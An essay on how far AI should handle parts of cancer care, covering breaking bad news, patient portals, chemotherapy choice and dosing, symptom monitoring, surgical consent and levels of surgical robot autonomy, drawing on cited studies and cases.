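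Strategy is the plan for what happens next. The doctor asks whether the patient is ready to discuss treatment, goes through the options and checks for misunderstandings, because patients tend to overestimate what treatment will do. Software is well suited to much of this, since it can book appointments, write a summary and answer questions at any hour. If it did the whole step, the patient would lose the chance to settle the plan with someone who has the authority to change it.

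Baile and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the protocol entirely from data and that its usefulness to patients was still an open question.

### Whether the manner of telling makes a difference

The best trial of training doctors to give bad news took place in Japan. *Oncology Communication Skills Training* (Stovall, 2015) reports that Fujimori and colleagues randomly assigned 30 oncologists to a two-day workshop or to no training. Afterwards, the trained doctors' patients were less depressed and trusted their doctors more than the untrained doctors' patients did, but they were no less anxious and no more satisfied with how their doctors had communicated. Only 30 of the 153 eligible oncologists took part, and critics noted that the researchers recruited patients generally, so some may not have been about to hear bad news. The trial is reasonable evidence that doctors can learn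 to give bad news in a way that helps patients somewhat.

Other experiments use filmed consultations. In *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, Kühne, Fauth and colleagues (2021) showed 136 patients a video of a practitioner giving a diagnosis with or without empathy. Patients found the empathic practitioner more trustworthy. Evidence on understanding is mixed. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes one trial in which people remembered more when the doctor added supportive words and another in which they didn't.

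The evidence that a badly handled conversation affects patients' later choices is mainly expert opinion. In The ASCO Post's *Breaking Bad News Badly Can Add to Upset*, Walter Baile and Daniel Epner warn that it may lead patients to continue treatment that no longer helps, or to miss out on palliative care. This is plausible and would be the most serious of the three consequences, but a trial would have to follow patients' decisions for months to show it.

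Whether patients hear bad news by phone or in person seems to matter less than one might expect. *The Disclosure of Bad News Over the Phone vs. in Person* (Mueller, Beck and colleagues, 2023) pooled the available studies and found no difference in anxiety, depression or symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The difference in anxiety was 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.35. This estimate comes from three studies with 285 participants, so it can't exclude a modest effect.

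These studies also left out many of the people most likely to mind being told by phone. In a Danish trial of patients with suspected chest cancers, 151 of the 492 eligible patients wouldn't accept random assignment to a phone call or a visit. Participants had already had calls about their symptoms and the doctors' suspicions, so the final call can't have been a complete surprise. In an American survey of 434 patients that Mueller and colleagues also include, average satisfaction was 47.2 among patients told by telephone and 68.2 among those told in person. Patients were also more satisfied if the conversation had lasted over ten minutes or covered treatment, so satisfaction may have been lower for phone calls simply because they were shorter.

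Every one of these comparisons had a human on the other end, so they don't show how patients would do if software told them.

### A doctor on a robot's screen

In March 2019, Ernest Quintana, 78, was in intensive care with failing lungs at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Fremont, California. His granddaughter was alone with him when a nurse said a doctor would be making rounds. A wheeled robot then came in, with a doctor speaking by live video on its screen. The doctor said nothing more could be done for Quintana's lungs and discussed morphine to keep him comfortable. Quintana had trouble hearing, so his granddaughter had to repeat the news to him. He died soon afterwards.

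His family told reporters that a person in the room should have given him this news. Kaiser Permanente said that it regretted falling short of the family's expectations, and that the video visit had followed earlier in-person conversations with doctors.

No AI was involved. A doctor judged the case and spoke every word, which is more human involvement than a human in the loop requires, yet Quintana's family felt a machine had told him. Most of what went wrong falls under the setting step of SPIKES. The rest of his close family wasn't there, he couldn't hear properly, and nobody had warned his granddaughter what sort of visit it would be. The telephone studies give some reason to think that distance alone wasn't the problem, since their participants had agreed to the possibility of a call and Quintana had no such choice.

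### The Cures Act and immediate release

Patient portals, the websites or apps where patients can see their own medical records, are the closest thing to a large-scale trial of disclosure without a clinician. Hospitals once decided for themselves what to show and when. Many held back results that might upset or confuse people, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that might show cancer, so that a clinician could discuss them first.

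The 21st Century Cures Act, a US federal law, prohibits "information blocking". The rule implementing this took effect on April 5, 2021, and requires hospitals to make nearly all test results available electronically, without delay, to patients who ask for them. Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, explain that the US health department considers a broad policy of delaying results likely to be information blocking, even when no clinician has seen the results yet. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, so many hospitals now release everything automatically. A surgeon may still telephone the patient first, but has to do so before the result is released.

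Richwine and colleagues analysed a 2024 national survey that included 6,045 adults with recent test results. Fifty-eight percent had seen results on a portal before hearing from a clinician, and only 28 percent said anyone had offered them a choice about this. Of those who had looked first, 66 percent said they understood the results well or very well. By comparison, 89 percent of patients with a recent visit said clinicians usually or always explained things clearly, though the two questions used different scales.

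### Learning about cancer from a portal

*Patient Perspectives on Electronic Communication of Cancer Diagnoses* (JAMA Network Open, June 2026), by Sheena Bhalla and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, reports a survey of 2,412 people diagnosed with cancer between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 84 percent had learned of their diagnosis from a clinician and 7 percent from the patient portal. Some were diagnosed before the 2021 federal rule that gave patients immediate access to test results, so the share who learn from the portal could well be higher now.

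AuntMinnie's *Growing number of patients getting cancer diagnosis from portal access* also reports that, of those who learned from the portal, 71 percent were at home, 59 percent were alone, and 48 percent searched the internet for more information. Only 14 percent discussed the result with their clinical team within a day, and 45 percent did so within three days. More than a fifth waited over a week. Among the 361 people whose cancer had come back, 27 percent learned of the recurrence from the portal, perhaps because people in follow-up have frequent scans and check for the results.

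The survey also asked how people would want to learn of a new or recurrent cancer in future.

| How they first learned | Would prefer a clinician | Would prefer the portal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone surveyed | 75% | 23% |
| From a clinician | 79% | 20% |
| From the portal | 42% | 54% |

Most people in the bottom row would choose the portal again, but this may overstate how well portals suit patients in general, because people who check their portals often are more likely both to find a diagnosis there and to like getting results that way. Even in this group, 42 percent would switch to a clinician, while only 20 percent of those who heard from a clinician would switch to the portal.

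Only 17 percent of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who did were more often older, male, white and married than those who didn't. According to UT Southwestern's *Should patients learn they have cancer from an online portal?* (2026), men were more likely to prefer the portal, so having more men among the respondents may have slightly inflated support for it. Some respondents were also recalling a diagnosis from six years earlier.

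An earlier survey seems to contradict this one. In *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 people at four US medical centres and found that 96 percent wanted results as soon as they were ready, even if no clinician had seen them. Among those whose latest results were abnormal, 95 percent did. The share was also 96 percent at UT Southwestern, one of the four centres, so a difference between hospitals can't explain the gap between the surveys.

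Part of the explanation is that the researchers asked different groups of people. Steitz and colleagues included only people who had already used a portal to look at test results, and three of the four centres recruited from lists of patients who had volunteered to hear about research. Bhalla and colleagues asked people with cancer, whether or not they used a portal.

The surveys also involved different kinds of results. In the earlier one, three-quarters of people had looked at blood tests, and more than half had normal results. An abnormal result may be only slightly high cholesterol, but 16.5 percent of people with abnormal results became more worried after seeing them, compared with 5 percent of those with normal results. Most people in the earlier survey were judging immediate release after an experience that had gone reasonably well, whereas everyone in the later one had once received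 a cancer diagnosis.

The two surveys also asked about different things, Steitz and colleagues about access to results and Bhalla and colleagues about how people would want to learn the news. Someone can want a result to be available at once and still hope that her doctor calls before she opens it. A hospital could satisfy most people in both surveys by having a clinician call on the day the result is ready.

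Dutch hospitals have let patients choose when to see their laboratory results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes a study in which most portal users chose a one-day delay. Some later shortened it because they wanted time to prepare for appointments. Others had chosen longer delays because they found the results hard to understand. These choices are better evidence of what patients want than survey answers, because the patients experienced the consequences.

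### State laws that allow a delay

California, Kentucky and Texas have passed laws that allow hospitals to delay the release of cancer-related and other sensitive results on portals, HealthDay (2026) reports. A delay gives the clinician time to call but doesn't ensure that they do. In the UT Southwestern survey, 55 percent of the portal group hadn't discussed their result after three days. If clinics worked no faster, those patients would still find the report by themselves after a three-day hold. Clinics might work faster if they knew when the report would appear, and researchers could study the three states to see whether they have.

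A fixed delay also makes every patient wait because some would prefer to. The woman with the lump may be sleeping badly and want her result as soon as it is ready. The 535 people in the Texas survey who preferred the portal would presumably object to a compulsory delay. Asking each patient whether they want to wait avoids this problem, and the federal objection is to broad policies of delay, not to a patient's own request to wait.

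*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, a qualitative study of people diagnosed in the previous six months, found that participants used chatbots to interpret screenshots of their reports before any clinician had explained the results. A patient who can't follow the pathologist's wording may therefore learn from a chatbot that she has cancer, even though no hospital decided to use one for this.

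### Ratings of empathy in written messages

Chatbots seem to explain diagnoses well in written answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, describes a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues that compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. Clinicians who didn't know who had written each answer rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 4.6 percent of the physicians'. In a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, 64 patients rated the empathy of answers to 100 real questions on a five-point scale. ChatGPT averaged 4.18 and physicians averaged 2.70. One study in the review found no significant difference.

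These results deserve attention because doctors often give bad news poorly. *Breaking Bad News*, a 2026 report on a survey of women with gynaecological cancer, found that only 47 percent were satisfied with how they had received bad news, and 95 percent thought that doctors needed to deliver it better. A considerate message from a program might be kinder than a rushed conversation in a corridor.

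But the ratings cover something much narrower than disclosure. Ayers and colleagues' raters read answers to other people's questions, and nobody in that study had just learned they had cancer. Length may account for some of the difference, since *Empathy AI in healthcare* found that longer responses got higher ratings for compassion, and a model can write three paragraphs in the time a doctor takes to type one line. Blinding the raters makes the comparison of wording fairer, but a real patient would usually know, or want to know, who was writing to her. That knowledge affected satisfaction in Cavalier and colleagues' survey.

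A written answer also leaves out most of SPIKES. The writer can't choose the setting, see the reader's face or stop halfway. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of empathy comparisons, found no studies that compared voice-based chatbots with clinicians. A high rating doesn't show that a patient was less distressed a month later or understood her options better.

*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* responds to the complaint that software can't really be empathic. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and a program could plausibly do both without feeling anything. The response seems right by that definition, but the program would still have to work out what a patient feels from what she types, and she may type very little in the first minute after learning that she has cancer.

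A trial could settle more of this. Researchers could ask patients awaiting biopsies whether they would accept hearing their diagnosis from either a clinician or a voice program with a clinician on call, then compare their distress, recall and treatment choices. Judging by the Danish trial, many would refuse, so the result would apply only to people already comfortable with the idea.

### A human by default, at the speed the patient chooses

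Until there is such evidence, a clinician should tell patients about a serious diagnosis unless they have asked for something else. Three-quarters of the cancer patients surveyed want this. It also takes fairly little time. A hospital that finds 40 new cancers a week would need ten hours of clinicians' time to make a 15-minute call to each patient, and much of that time would be spent on explanations that somebody has to give anyway. The clinician doesn't need to be the one who made the diagnosis, and can give the news by phone if the patient is happy with that.

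Clinicians should ask patients how soon and by what means they want to receive a result when they order the test. The woman with the lump might ask for a telephone call on the evening the result arrives, when her sister can be there. Another patient might ask to see the report immediately and have a call the next morning. Either should be able to change her mind before the result comes. Clinicians should ask everyone, including people having routine scans, so that the question doesn't suggest bad news.

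Hospitals would also need to decide which results count as serious. A list of diagnoses would catch cancer but could miss a finding that ends a young woman's hope of having children. Baile and colleagues define bad news by its effect on how a person sees their future, and laboratory codes don't record that effect. Software could flag likely cases from the report, and the clinician who ordered the test could add others based on what they know about the patient.

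AI can help the clinician prepare by spotting the biopsy report as soon as the pathologist signs it, finding a free half hour for the surgeon, and drafting an explanation in plain language. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, give some support for using AI drafts, though they used written scenarios about end-of-life care at a single hospital. The surgeon still has to read the draft carefully, because it would be terrible to tell the patient the wrong cancer stage.

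After the conversation, a program with access to the patient's report could answer questions the patient forgot to ask, but this may not help everyone. In *The efficacy of audiotapes in promoting psychological well-being in cancer patients*, McHugh, Lewis and colleagues (1995) recorded consultations in which 117 patients were due to hear bad news and gave a random half of them the tape to play at home. Six months later, those with the tape remembered more about their illness but were no less distressed, and patients with a poor prognosis seemed to do worse with it. Hospitals should therefore offer a summary or a chatbot without pressing patients to use it.

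Some of the patient's questions should go back to a person. The program can explain what "grade 2" means. But if she asks whether she is going to die, and nobody has discussed her prognosis with her, an answer would be a new disclosure. The program should tell her that this is a question for her surgeon and arrange for the surgeon to call her that day.

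## Chemotherapy: choosing, dosing and continuing treatment

Once the woman with the lump knows she has cancer, her doctors may suggest chemotherapy, drugs that kill dividing cells. The drugs damage healthy cells too, so patients usually receive them in cycles of two or three weeks, with time to recover between doses. Doctors give adjuvant chemotherapy after surgery to kill any cancer cells the surgeon couldn't see.

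A course of chemotherapy involves at least five decisions, and the tests for sorting decisions produce a different result for each. Proposals that bar AI from prescribing chemotherapy treat it as one decision with very high stakes.

| Decision | Harm of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? | Dependence on values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to treat | A recurrence that drugs would have prevented, or lasting damage from drugs she didn't need | Rarely | Almost never in a single patient | High |
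| Which regimen | Weaker treatment or avoidable side effects | Partly, by switching after a cycle or two | Sometimes, from scans or symptoms | Moderate |
| What dose | Anything from weak treatment to death | Not after the infusion | Yes, if someone recalculates it beforehand | Low |
| Whether to give today's cycle | A serious infection, or a delay | A delay, mostly | Usually, from that day's blood tests | Low |
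| When to reduce or stop | Permanent nerve damage, or giving up too early | Partly | Slowly | High |

### Whether to have chemotherapy at all

The International Adjuvant Lung Cancer Trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2004, enrolled 1,867 people whose lung tumours had been removed and randomly assigned them to cisplatin-based chemotherapy or no chemotherapy. After five years, 44.5 percent of the chemotherapy group were alive, compared with 40.4 percent of the others, or about four more people for every 100 treated. These figures include the deaths of the 0.8 percent of the chemotherapy group who were killed by the drugs. Cisplatin can also permanently damage hearing and the nerves in the hands and feet.

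Suppose, as an invented figure, that the drug leaves one patient in five with lasting hearing loss or numbness. Let w be how bad the patient considers that damage, as a fraction of how bad it would be to die within five years. Treatment is worthwhile to that patient when

**0.041 > 0.2 × w, or equivalently w < 0.205**

A piano tuner might set w at a third and decline treatment, while a parent of young children might set it at a twentieth and accept. Both could understand the figures perfectly, and neither would be mistaken.

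When the researchers reported longer follow-up in 2010, the overall survival difference was no longer statistically clear, and treated patients had died at a higher rate than the others after the fifth year. A pooled analysis of five cisplatin trials found a survival gain of 5.4 percentage points at five years, so the early benefit is probably real. But a patient who most wants to survive the next five years has more reason to accept chemotherapy than one who is thinking about the next fifteen.

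Software can estimate the gain for a particular tumour, and may well do so better than an oncologist working from memory. But only the patient can supply w, and she should have a clinician to help her work it out. Most cancer patients also seem to want AI only under a doctor's guidance, according to *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review of 19 studies by Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues.

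### Choosing a regimen: AI compared with tumour boards

To test how well AI chooses a regimen (a set combination of drugs, doses and intervals), researchers usually give it cases that a tumour board has discussed and count how often the two agree. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 such studies with 3,845 patients. In breast cancer, newer models in the GPT-4 family matched boards on standard treatments in 80 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 16 to 50 percent for older models. Agreement was much lower for harder decisions, at 38 percent for second-line treatment of head and neck cancer, given when the first treatment fails, and 20 to 60 percent for complex sarcomas, a group of rare tumours.

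HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers, has produced one of the better recent results. It routes each case to guideline flowcharts, a memory of more than 2,000 past tumor board discussions, or an analysis of the cancer's mutations. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) reports 81.8 percent agreement with tumor board decisions on 555 cases from a second hospital. In a one-month silent trial, where the agent ran alongside the board without affecting care, agreement was 82.8 percent on 64 consecutive cases. Reviewers found invented content in 2 of 664 cases.

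Other systems have done worse. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a prospective study of 17 patients, two small models run on the hospital's own computers named the board's first-line treatment in 35 and 41 percent of cases. A system that would be a poor replacement for the board can still be useful as a prompt. The board improved its advice for one patient after a model flagged that nobody had done a follow-up examination.

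Agreement rates also provide little information about the errors. Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, tested several models on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil. They scored each answer against a list of points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models tested, had written the list with access to the treatment the patient received. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.594 out of 1. Average scores were lowest for stage III cancers, where doctors have to put drugs, surgery and radiotherapy in the right order.

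An oncologist then checked ten answers from another high-scoring system claim by claim and found 75 errors. Fifteen were wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 were missing recommendations, which together average nearly three per patient. In another 17, the advice was right but the reason given for it was wrong. The rest were mainly faulty citations, outdated claims and overconfidence. The system made these errors even though a second agent checked its facts.

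The oncologist took an average of 1 hour and 35 minutes to check each case, which included verifying every citation. A doctor who checked only the drugs would need less time. But at anything close to that speed, the effort of review, k, is so large that the doctor might as well write the plan from scratch. A doctor who went much faster would probably miss some errors.

### Why agreement with a board is weak evidence

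Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, asked four models to choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests in 107 cases of pancreatic and bile duct cancer from a Korean hospital. The models' first answers agreed with the board's in 48.6 to 72.9 percent of cases.

The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients. A program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have scored 72.0 percent, more than three of the four models and with only one fewer correct answer than the best. It would also have missed all 25 patients the board chose for surgery. The models did better than that on surgery, but surgery was still where they were least reliable.

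Jo and colleagues also submitted every case four times. Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8 percent of comparisons, and GPT-4o's in 30.2 percent. Newer models have since replaced these and may be more consistent. But a single agreement rate doesn't show this variation, and a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which of four identical requests her doctor sent.

Even a stable, high agreement rate doesn't show whether a machine is more or less accurate than the board, because boards make mistakes. Suppose each case has one right answer, the board finds it 90 percent of the time, and the machine agrees with the board 82 percent of the time. If the board is right whenever they disagree, the machine is right 72 percent of the time. If instead the machine is right whenever the board is wrong, it is right 92 percent of the time.

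Many cases don't have one right answer. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, a study of 30 patients, found that ChatGPT tended to depart from the guidelines in the same cases as the board, which suggests that those cases called for discretion. Measured agreement also depends on how plans are scored. Jo and colleagues sorted plans by their first treatment, so they counted "drugs, then surgery" as disagreeing with "surgery".

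IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how much a high rate of agreement with doctors can mislead. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it, and hospitals in several countries bought it. In a study published in Annals of Oncology in 2018, doctors at Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru compared its advice with their own tumor board's decisions on 638 breast cancer cases. They reported that Watson listed the board's choice as recommended or worth considering in 93 percent of cases. The figure had been 73 percent before the board reviewed the cases on which it had disagreed with Watson, which it did because new drugs and guidelines had appeared since its original decisions.

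That same year, the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson. According to the documents, its trainers had used small numbers of hypothetical patients, so Watson had largely learned the preferences of a few specialists in New York. It had given dangerous advice in some cases despite high agreement on ordinary ones. IBM later stopped selling it.

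A better test would randomly assign tumor boards to work with or without the software, then compare patients' survival, serious side effects and how they felt about their choice. In the meantime, a cheaper step is to have specialists judge the cases where the board and the software disagreed, without knowing which plan came from the software, and grade each error by how much harm it would do.

Software can still help choose regimens. In December 2026 the NCCN (2026), an alliance of US cancer centres that writes widely used guidelines, announced a chat tool that answers only from those guidelines and links to the relevant passage. This should reduce invented references and outdated advice, but it won't help with facts that nobody entered. Konzmann and colleagues describe disagreements that arose because the model's input left out that the patient was frail or that the hospital couldn't provide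 a treatment. For now, software can reasonably list the options and the evidence, and an oncologist who has met the patient should approve the choice.

### Calculating a dose of carboplatin

Dosing is closer to arithmetic. Carboplatin, a relative of cisplatin that doctors use for some breast cancers, leaves the body mostly through the kidneys, so a patient with weak kidneys needs less of it. Hilary Calvert and colleagues published the usual formula in 1989:

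**dose in mg = target AUC × (GFR + 25)**

AUC, the area under the curve, measures the body's total exposure to carboplatin over time. GFR, the glomerular filtration rate, is how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute. The 25 allows for carboplatin that leaves the body by routes other than the kidneys.

Hospitals often estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A common formula for women is (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL). If the woman with the lump is 58, weighs 65 kg and has a creatinine of 0.8, her estimated GFR is 79. For a target AUC of 5, her dose is 5 × (79 + 25) = 520 mg.

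Now suppose that the 0.8 is a month old and her creatinine has risen to 1.4. Her GFR is really about 45, and the right dose is 350 mg. A correct calculation using the old creatinine would still give 520 mg. At that dose, her exposure would be 520 ÷ 70, or an AUC of 7.4, nearly 50% more than her doctors intended. Her white cells and platelets could fall far enough to cause a dangerous infection or bleeding.

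Safety limits only partly protect against data-entry errors. If someone enters her weight in pounds (143) instead of kilograms (65), the formula gives a GFR of 173 and a dose of 990 mg. The FDA advises capping the estimated GFR at 125, which lowers the dose to 750 mg. That is less dangerous but still 44 percent too high, and the mistake is harder to spot because a large, healthy patient might receive that dose.

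Software should calculate the dose, because tired staff can misplace a decimal point. It can also reject an out-of-date blood test or flag a weight that has doubled since the last visit. Some wrong inputs would still get through. For example, a frail patient with little muscle produces little creatinine, so her blood test makes her kidneys look healthier than they are. A pharmacist or nurse who sees her might catch the error.

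### Independent checks and the Dana-Farber overdoses

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and the Oncology Nursing Society set safety standards for cancer drugs in the United States. The current version, ASCO's *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), requires a qualified licensed practitioner to sign every order. For infusions and injections, it then requires four verifications:

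1. Before anyone prepares the drug, staff check the order, including the dose calculation and the values used in it.
2. During preparation, another licensed clinician checks the vials, concentration and volume.
3. Before the drug goes to the patient, at least two licensed clinicians independently check the drug, dose, rate and route.
4. In the patient's presence, two licensed clinicians confirm her identity, the drug and the pump settings. One may do this by video.

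For a new treatment plan, two people must also verify the patient's height and weight. A case from Boston helps explain why simple multiplication gets so much checking.

In November 1994 Betsy Lehman, a 39-year-old health columnist at the Boston Globe, was in the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute for an experimental breast cancer treatment with high doses of cyclophosphamide. A research fellow apparently misread the trial's protocol. On each of four days, Lehman and another woman received the total dose intended for all four days, according to Leskovsek (1999), in *Chemotherapy Review*. Lehman died on December 3. The other woman survived with heart damage and later died of her cancer.

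Nurses, doctors and pharmacists missed the overdose on each of the four days, Glenn notes in *Learning From Disaster*. Crane writes in *Who caused this tragic medication mistake?* (2001) that there is evidence that some of them questioned the dose but assumed others had confirmed it. Lehman was violently ill, and her blood tests and heart tracing were abnormal, but *Time* reported that her doctors considered this normal for such an aggressive treatment. A data manager discovered the overdoses in February 1995.

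The standards call for people to check independently so that no one relies on the assumption that someone else has checked. If two people each miss one error in ten and work separately, about one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second person trusts the first, the rate is closer to one in ten, and more signatures given on trust don't lower it.

A program that compared the order with the protocol could have stopped the infusion on the first day. But an ordinary dose limit might not have, because the trial deliberately exceeded ordinary doses and staff could have expected to override the warning. Someone would have had to enter the trial's own limits from a protocol document that the hospital's initial investigation found "confusing and incorrect" in places. Anyone who misread it while setting up the software would have given every patient in the trial the same overdose.

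A program can replace one of the dose calculations, provided that it isn't the only check and gets its data independently. Two programs that read the same wrong weight from the same record will agree, but their agreement won't reveal the error. A hospital would do better to have software calculate the dose while a pharmacist confirms the weight, the date of the blood test and the protocol. The pharmacist's check takes a few minutes, which is a small burden compared with the harm a wrong infusion can cause.

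### Giving today's cycle, reducing the dose and stopping

On the morning of each cycle, staff check whether the patient has recovered enough from the last one. The ASCO standards require a new assessment that includes vital signs, side effects and how well the patient is functioning. They also require each order to state which results should delay or change the dose. Software can instantly compare every blood count with those limits.

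It makes sense to let software delay an infusion by itself but not start one. The standards already make a similar distinction, allowing spoken orders for chemotherapy only to hold or stop it. A patient loses a morning if the program wrongly holds a cycle, but she may get a fatal infection if it wrongly releases one while her white cells are low. Repeated delays can make curative treatment less effective, though, so a clinician should review each hold the same day and overrule the program when it is wrong.

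Dose reductions often follow a table too, with a set cut for each severity of side effect, but the decision also depends on the patient's priorities. Someone who sews for a living may want a smaller dose as soon as her fingertips tingle, while another patient would rather lose feeling in her fingertips than risk undertreating the cancer. The patient who sews can't safely wait to see how bad the numbness gets, because nerve damage from cisplatin may keep worsening for months after the last dose. Software can screen for tingling at every visit and prompt an early discussion about the dose. Unless the symptoms are dangerous, the patient and her oncologist should decide whether to reduce it.

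Stopping chemotherapy for good is the least suitable of these decisions for a machine, particularly when the cancer is advanced and the drugs can prolong life but not cure the disease. The choice depends on how the patient wants to spend the remaining time, and it involves breaking the news that treatment has stopped working. There is also some evidence that models recommend too much treatment. In a study of brain tumours that Konzmann and colleagues describe, ChatGPT-4 agreed with experts on clear-cut cases but systematically recommended too much treatment in uncertain ones. If the same tendency affected decisions about stopping, patients could spend their last weeks receiving chemotherapy without being asked whether they wanted it.

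### Monitoring symptoms between visits

Most side effects of chemotherapy appear at home. Patients may not mention them until the next appointment, when a treatable problem may have become an emergency. Much of the detection of side effects can be automated so that they are found sooner, and the evidence for automated detection is better than the evidence for AI that chooses drugs.

In a trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering, Ethan Basch and colleagues randomly assigned 766 patients with advanced cancer to usual care or to reporting 12 common symptoms through a website. When a symptom was severe or getting worse, the system emailed a nurse. The patients who reported symptoms lived a median of 31.2 months, compared with 26.0 months for the others, according to results published in JAMA in 2017. A later trial by Basch's group across 52 community practices, called PRO-TECT, found better symptom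 control and physical function but no difference in survival, so the evidence is stronger for an improvement in patients' daily lives than for longer survival.

Neither system needed a language model. A program can use a fixed rule to tell a patient on chemotherapy to ring the hospital at once if her temperature reaches 38 °C. The rule should apply even if she feels well, because an infection can become fatal within hours when white cells are low. A false alarm means a phone call and perhaps a blood test. For mild nausea, the program can remind her to take the tablets she already has and ask again the next day.

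Nurses acted on the alerts in these trials, so using the software without nurses would be untested. If a clinic has 200 patients who report weekly and one report in ten raises an alert, nurses would make 20 calls a week instead of 200, but the clinic would still need someone to make them, including on nights and weekends. The ASCO standards already require clinics to give patients round-the-clock access to a licensed practitioner. The program should also alert a nurse when a patient who normally reports misses a day or two, because the patient may be too ill to report.

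## Surgery: deciding to operate and carrying out the operation

Whether the woman with the breast lump should have an operation depends partly on what she wants. She can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but whatever the surgeon then removes is gone permanently. Carrying out the operation is a control problem of moving instruments through bleeding, shifting tissue without damaging anything nearby. A machine could become very good at this and still be unsuited to deciding whether a patient should have an operation.

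### Consent after Montgomery

The leading British ruling on what a surgeon must tell a patient before operating is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck after the head has emerged. Montgomery's obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small, and she believed that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulder got stuck, he was deprived of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to free him, and he has cerebral palsy.

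The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The duty has narrow exceptions, such as when an unconscious patient needs urgent treatment.

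The judges separated assessing the risks, which takes professional skill, from deciding which risks to run, which is up to the patient and may depend on non-medical considerations. Software can do much of the assessment, but a better prediction wouldn't have settled this case, because both sides agreed on the 9 to 10 percent risk of dystocia. The lower courts focused on the tiny risk of a severe injury to the baby, while the Supreme Court considered the dystocia itself, an emergency that can also injure the mother. Whoever builds a risk calculator has to choose which outcomes it predicts, and could easily focus on severe injury to the baby, as the lower courts did.

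A cut-off can also hide a decision. The obstetrician would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms, but she estimated 3.9. Such estimates can be out by 10 percent either way, so the baby could have weighed from 3.5 to 4.3 kilograms. He weighed 4.25. A program using the same estimate and cut-off would not have offered a caesarean either.

### What risk calculators contribute

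Since 2013, the American College of Surgeons has offered a free online calculator that estimates a patient's chance of death and various complications within 30 days of an operation. The surgeon enters the planned operation and about 20 facts about the patient, such as age and diabetes, and the calculator bases its estimates on the records of earlier patients. The surgeon can raise the estimate if the patient looks frailer than one would expect from these facts.

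These figures are useful to a patient whose surgeon calls every risk "small" or is a little too keen to operate. However, the records come from people who had surgery, so they don't show what would happen if she declined. They also stop at 30 days, but she may care more about whether she can lift her arm next year.

Long-running trials found similar survival whether surgeons removed the whole breast or removed only the lump and followed it with radiotherapy, so the most important prediction doesn't help the woman with the lump choose between them. Suppose a calculator gives her a 20 percent chance of needing a second operation if she keeps the breast. One woman in her position would accept that risk, while another would rather lose the breast than wait for a second set of results. Both need the figure, but a more accurate one wouldn't lead them to the same choice.

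The patient should therefore go through the estimate with a surgeon before the hospital books a date. The UK Supreme Court said that "bombarding the patient with technical information" doesn't fulfil a doctor's duty, and neither does routinely asking for a signature. Having a program send her a list of forty complications and a box to tick wouldn't fulfil that duty either.

### The 0 to 5 scale for surgical robots

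Engineers grade surgical robots on a scale borrowed from self-driving cars. The names below come from *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, and the descriptions draw on two reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* and *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*.

| Level | Name | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing by itself |
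| 1 | Robot assistance | Steadies or refines movements that the surgeon controls |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | Carries out a specific subtask under supervision |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | Carries out a plan that a human has approved |
| 4 | High-level autonomy | Makes and adjusts its own plan while a surgeon oversees it |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates without a human |

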